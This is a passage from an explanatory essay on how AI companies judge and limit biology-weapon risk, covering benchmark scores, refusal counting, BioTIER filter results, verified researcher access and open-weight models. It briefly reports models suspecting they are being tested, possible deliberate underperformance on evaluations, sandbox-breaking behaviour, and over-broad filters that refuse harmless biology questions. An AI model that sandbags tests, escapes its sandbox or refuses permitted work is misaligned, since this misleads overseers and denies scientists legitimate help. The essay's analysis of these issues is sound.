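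OpenAI's method is easier for outsiders to check, because they can compare a score with a published number. Those numbers are rough, though, because some come from very small groups of scientists. Anthropic can weigh evidence that no pass mark would capture, but readers cannot easily tell whether somewhat higher results would have changed its decision.

### What a score can justify

Ho and Berg's point that low scores are stronger evidence than high ones explains much of this cautious wording. A low score gives a company a good argument for releasing a model with lighter protection. Anthropic made this kind of judgement about Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that it considers to be of limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons. A high score removes that argument without providing evidence that the model is dangerous, although news reports about models "beating virologists"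 can easily give that impression.

A low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have done better. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because further training or better prompting might bring out more ability. Refusals can also hide what a model knows. OpenAI's October 2026 release of GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, showed how much they can hide. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, and differs mainly in what it will answer and who can use it.

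On OpenAI's 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Astra's raw score therefore understated its ability considerably. OpenAI's cautious method, which counts refusals as correct, overstated it by a smaller amount, since it gave Astra 90.0% but gives Rosalind-6 only 85.0%. The expert threshold of 80% lies between Rosalind-6's two scores, which are four questions apart, so the way refusals are counted determines whether the model reaches it.

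A model might also do worse because it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mowshowitz worries about deliberate underperformance in OpenAI's biology tests, though he offers no evidence that it happened. If such underperformance became common, low scores would be much less reassuring.

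### Acting early or waiting for the laboratory

Whether to act on question scores depends partly on how bad a mistake in each direction would be. Suppose a baker suspects that a batch of loaves contains nuts missing from the label. Recalling the batch costs £2,000, and selling it would do £200,000 of harm if the nuts are there. A recall is worth it if the chance of nuts is above 1%, or above 2% if it would recover only half the loaves. A test that moved the baker's estimate from 50% to either 66% or 9% would not change the decision.

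People who favour acting early argue that even a small chance that an AI model could help with a mass-casualty attack would justify a filter, if the filter is cheap and works. They can also point out that companies replaced the models in Active Site's trial before anybody could read the results. Waiting for laboratory evidence about each model would usually mean acting after the model had been replaced. SecureBio's researchers did not wait for such evidence. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, the paper that introduced VCT, they proposed that governments and companies bring expert-level troubleshooting of risky virology into the existing rules for dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

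The case for waiting begins with the same trial, which found no clear gain on the core laboratory tasks. Refusing to answer a scientist's question slows their work now, while the benefit depends on an attacker who may not exist and whom the refusal may not stop. Withholding help with failed experiments could even delay a vaccine without anyone noticing. Amodei recommends limited rules while people learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones, and says that much more significant action would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". But he is writing mainly about governments. He calls voluntary steps by companies "a no-brainer", so his argument for patience gives a company little reason to leave out a filter.

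The two sides could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about what to do, because the benchmarks don't measure how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them a filter would stop, or how much the filter would slow down everyone else. A company can also start with strict safeguards and relax them later, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. This reduces the downside of acting early, provided the company actually goes back and checks.

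### Telling a student from an attacker

Restrictions work best when a dangerous request is easy to recognize, such as one for instructions to make a named weapon. But a student and an attacker can both ask why a culture keeps dying without mentioning a goal. Active Site's researchers chose their harmless tasks because the same skills matter for dangerous projects. A model that refused to help with such tasks would be useless to most biology students.

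A small error rate also becomes a large problem when attackers are rare. Suppose a company receives ten million troubleshooting questions about biology in a month, and 100 of them come from attackers. If a filter catches 95% of the attackers' questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 1,050 flagged questions would come from an attacker. These accuracy figures are optimistic, because no filter can separate an attacker's question from a harmless one with the same wording.

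Companies can learn more from an account's history than from one question. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The word "could" leaves their intent unclear, and scientists usually have ordinary reasons to ask about dangerous subjects.

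### Filters on dangerous topics

AI companies mostly cannot tell what a user intends, so they restrict help by subject. They train the model to refuse, and they add classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block some of them. BioTIER, SecureBio's test of these restrictions, has 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates. It measures whether a model refuses risky questions and whether it answers harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get full marks.

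| BioTIER group | Prompts | SecureBio's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: the narrow, highest-risk topics | 249 | Restrict |
| Biomedical Dual-Use: legitimate research open to misuse | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Related Biology: harmless topics, some close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 found that the model tended to discuss the concepts behind a risky question and withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this "likely limits uplift for novice actors", but that the concepts might still help experienced ones, for whom a general direction can be enough. The limit on novices is plausible when an experiment has failed, because a novice then needs the practical detail that the model left out. But this is the opinion of SecureBio's own testers, and the assessment involved no novices. OpenAI had switched off its biology classifiers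 for the assessment, so the released product would probably have blocked more. However, some refusals still contained useful information, and SecureBio did not systematically test how well the refusals would hold up against a determined user.

The form of the question may matter too. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions and only 0.1% of those on HPCT, although HPCT concerns pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Choosing true statements from a list reveals less than a long conversation about what to do next, which might explain the difference. The low refusal rates also mean that safeguards can't rely on the model to refuse every risky troubleshooting question and must depend more on classifiers.

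*BioTIER* (2026), the paper on the test, reports that models can refuse more dangerous prompts without refusing more ordinary biology questions, and that the share of dangerous prompts refused differed by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models. Later results show that a filter can also be too broad. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed several models in October and November 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives comparable results for Beam. The last column of the table is the share of hazardous prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused.

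| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Difference in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% | 36 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% | 56 points |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | About 98% | 78 points |
| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% | 62 points |

Within a week, Opus 5.5 went from answering about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts to about 82, while still refusing nearly every hazardous one. The earlier filter had evidently blocked many questions with no safety gain that BioTIER could detect. But many of the harmless prompts are close to the boundary, so the test overstates how often ordinary users are refused. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average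 includes people who never ask about biology.

Grok 4.7 looks best and Opus 5.5 on 29 October looks worst by the difference in refusals. That measure treats a dangerous answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad, and many people would not. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) uses a similar measure on 141 research prompts, arranged in sets of three that differ only in risk. In that study, Claude Opus 4.7 separated the risk levels 65% less well than earlier versions, without detecting risky prompts any better. Nine of 18 models hedged on the riskiest prompts but still helped, which a simple count of refusals misses.

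The safeguards mostly burden scientists in the restricted fields. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept them for subjects such as virology and toxicology. A good troubleshooter of virology experiments would be most useful to these scientists. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor but still blocks most biology research tasks. Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic also rates Opus 5 at CB-1, and the model has its own, less sensitive safeguards, so blocked users may still get useful help.

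### Verified access for professionals

A company can keep its strictest filters for the public and relax them for people it has checked. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of restriction, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI requires organisations that want GPT-Rosalind-6 to show a legitimate mission, a credible use and control over who can log in. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment.

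That last condition makes troubleshooting help much less convenient. A researcher whose experiment has just failed wants to know what to change before the next attempt, and a formal review could take longer than asking a colleague. Established companies can handle the paperwork more easily than a student or a small laboratory in a country with few biotechnology firms. Most people who get verified access already have experienced colleagues, so they tend to need the help least.

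Verification also gives more information about an organisation than about each person in it. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the sender worked in a US Army laboratory and would have passed almost any check. It is therefore worth keeping some limits for approved users. OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a reason for building refusals into the model itself. An early version of Astra with its classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of a set of dangerous design requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with full safeguards had refused every request, so ordinary users would not have noticed the weakness, but approved users with the classifiers off might have.

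### Leaving material out of training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by leaving it out of the training data. SecureBio designed BioTIER partly to help them decide what to leave out. This approach suits rare, specific facts, which may appear in only a few documents. Troubleshooting is harder to remove, because a model can work out why a culture died from general knowledge about cells, temperature and contamination. Leaving out enough to prevent that would also remove what students and doctors need.

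Filtering the training material might still weaken a model on the few problems that occur only in dangerous work. But verified scientists would lose the same knowledge unless the company trained a second model for professionals. A user could also supply a filtered-out paper in the conversation.

### Models that anyone can download

Filters and verified access work only while the developer controls the model. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. The developer can't see those conversations, close accounts or take the weights back, and users can retrain the model to refuse less. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data still works better than these safeguards after publication, though a user could train some of it back in.

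The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to make most of its safety decisions before release. In 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained a version of its open gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology, and concluded that even this version fell short of its High capability threshold. A model that passed that test in 2025 could fail under a later year's thresholds, but nobody can recall it once it has been released.

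Downloadable models also limit what a company can achieve with strict filters on its own models. An attacker can choose the most permissive capable model, and Weidener and Brkić found that refusal rates on the same biology prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. Because uplift depends on what other help is available, a filter on the best model removes only that model's advantage over the best unrestricted one. If downloadable models catch up within months, as they have in some cybersecurity tests, the filter mainly delays attackers' access to that advantage. A company might still want the delay, because it could test newer models in the meantime and governments could prepare.

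According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND recommends combining several safeguards: restricting access to models, screening orders for the materials that weapons need, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Order screening works the same way regardless of which model a person has used or how well that model can explain a failed experiment.
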